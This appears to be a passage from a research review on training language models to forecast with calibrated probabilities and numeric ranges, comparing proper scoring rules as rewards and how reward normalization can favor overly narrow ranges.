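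*GPU Forecasters* (2026) uses a setup closer to what a user would see. Its model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, reasons about a change to a program and then writes a probability for each of eight speedup bins. One of the rewards combines the CRPS of these probabilities with a bonus for picking the right bin.

Qin and Andriushchenko propose using their log interval score as a reward but don't test it, and no one else appears to have trained a model on the interval scores of its written ranges. The details of the training method could determine whether this works. In one common method, the model answers each question several times, and training favors the answers that score better than the group's average.

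Suppose one answer gives a correct 90% range and another gives a range half as wide with the same center. If errors are normally distributed, the narrow range gets the better interval score on 63% of questions, because it either contains the truth or misses it only slightly. Its average score is worse, 6.3 against 4.1, because its larger misses are penalized heavily. Some versions of the method, including the one Park and colleagues used, divide the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. With two answers per group, every question would count equally, and training would favor the narrow range because it scores better on most questions.

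In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) leave out this division to keep the rewards on their original scale. They trained GPT-OSS-120B on about 7,000 yes-or-no questions about news events, comparing five proper scores as rewards. All five improved the model's Brier score. The logarithmic score gave the lowest calibration error, 0.043 compared with 0.110 before training, while the Brier reward gave the best Brier score. The main comparison used one training run per reward, so some of the small differences could be due to chance.

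The choice of reward could matter more for numeric ranges because the CRPS penalizes narrow ranges lightly. A model trained with the CRPS as its reward might improve its centers but gain little from correcting its widths.

A fair test would also apply a simple correction, such as conformal prediction, to the untrained model. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, recommends comparing training and correction with the same model, data and computing budget. Otherwise, researchers may credit training with an improvement that a simple correction could have made.
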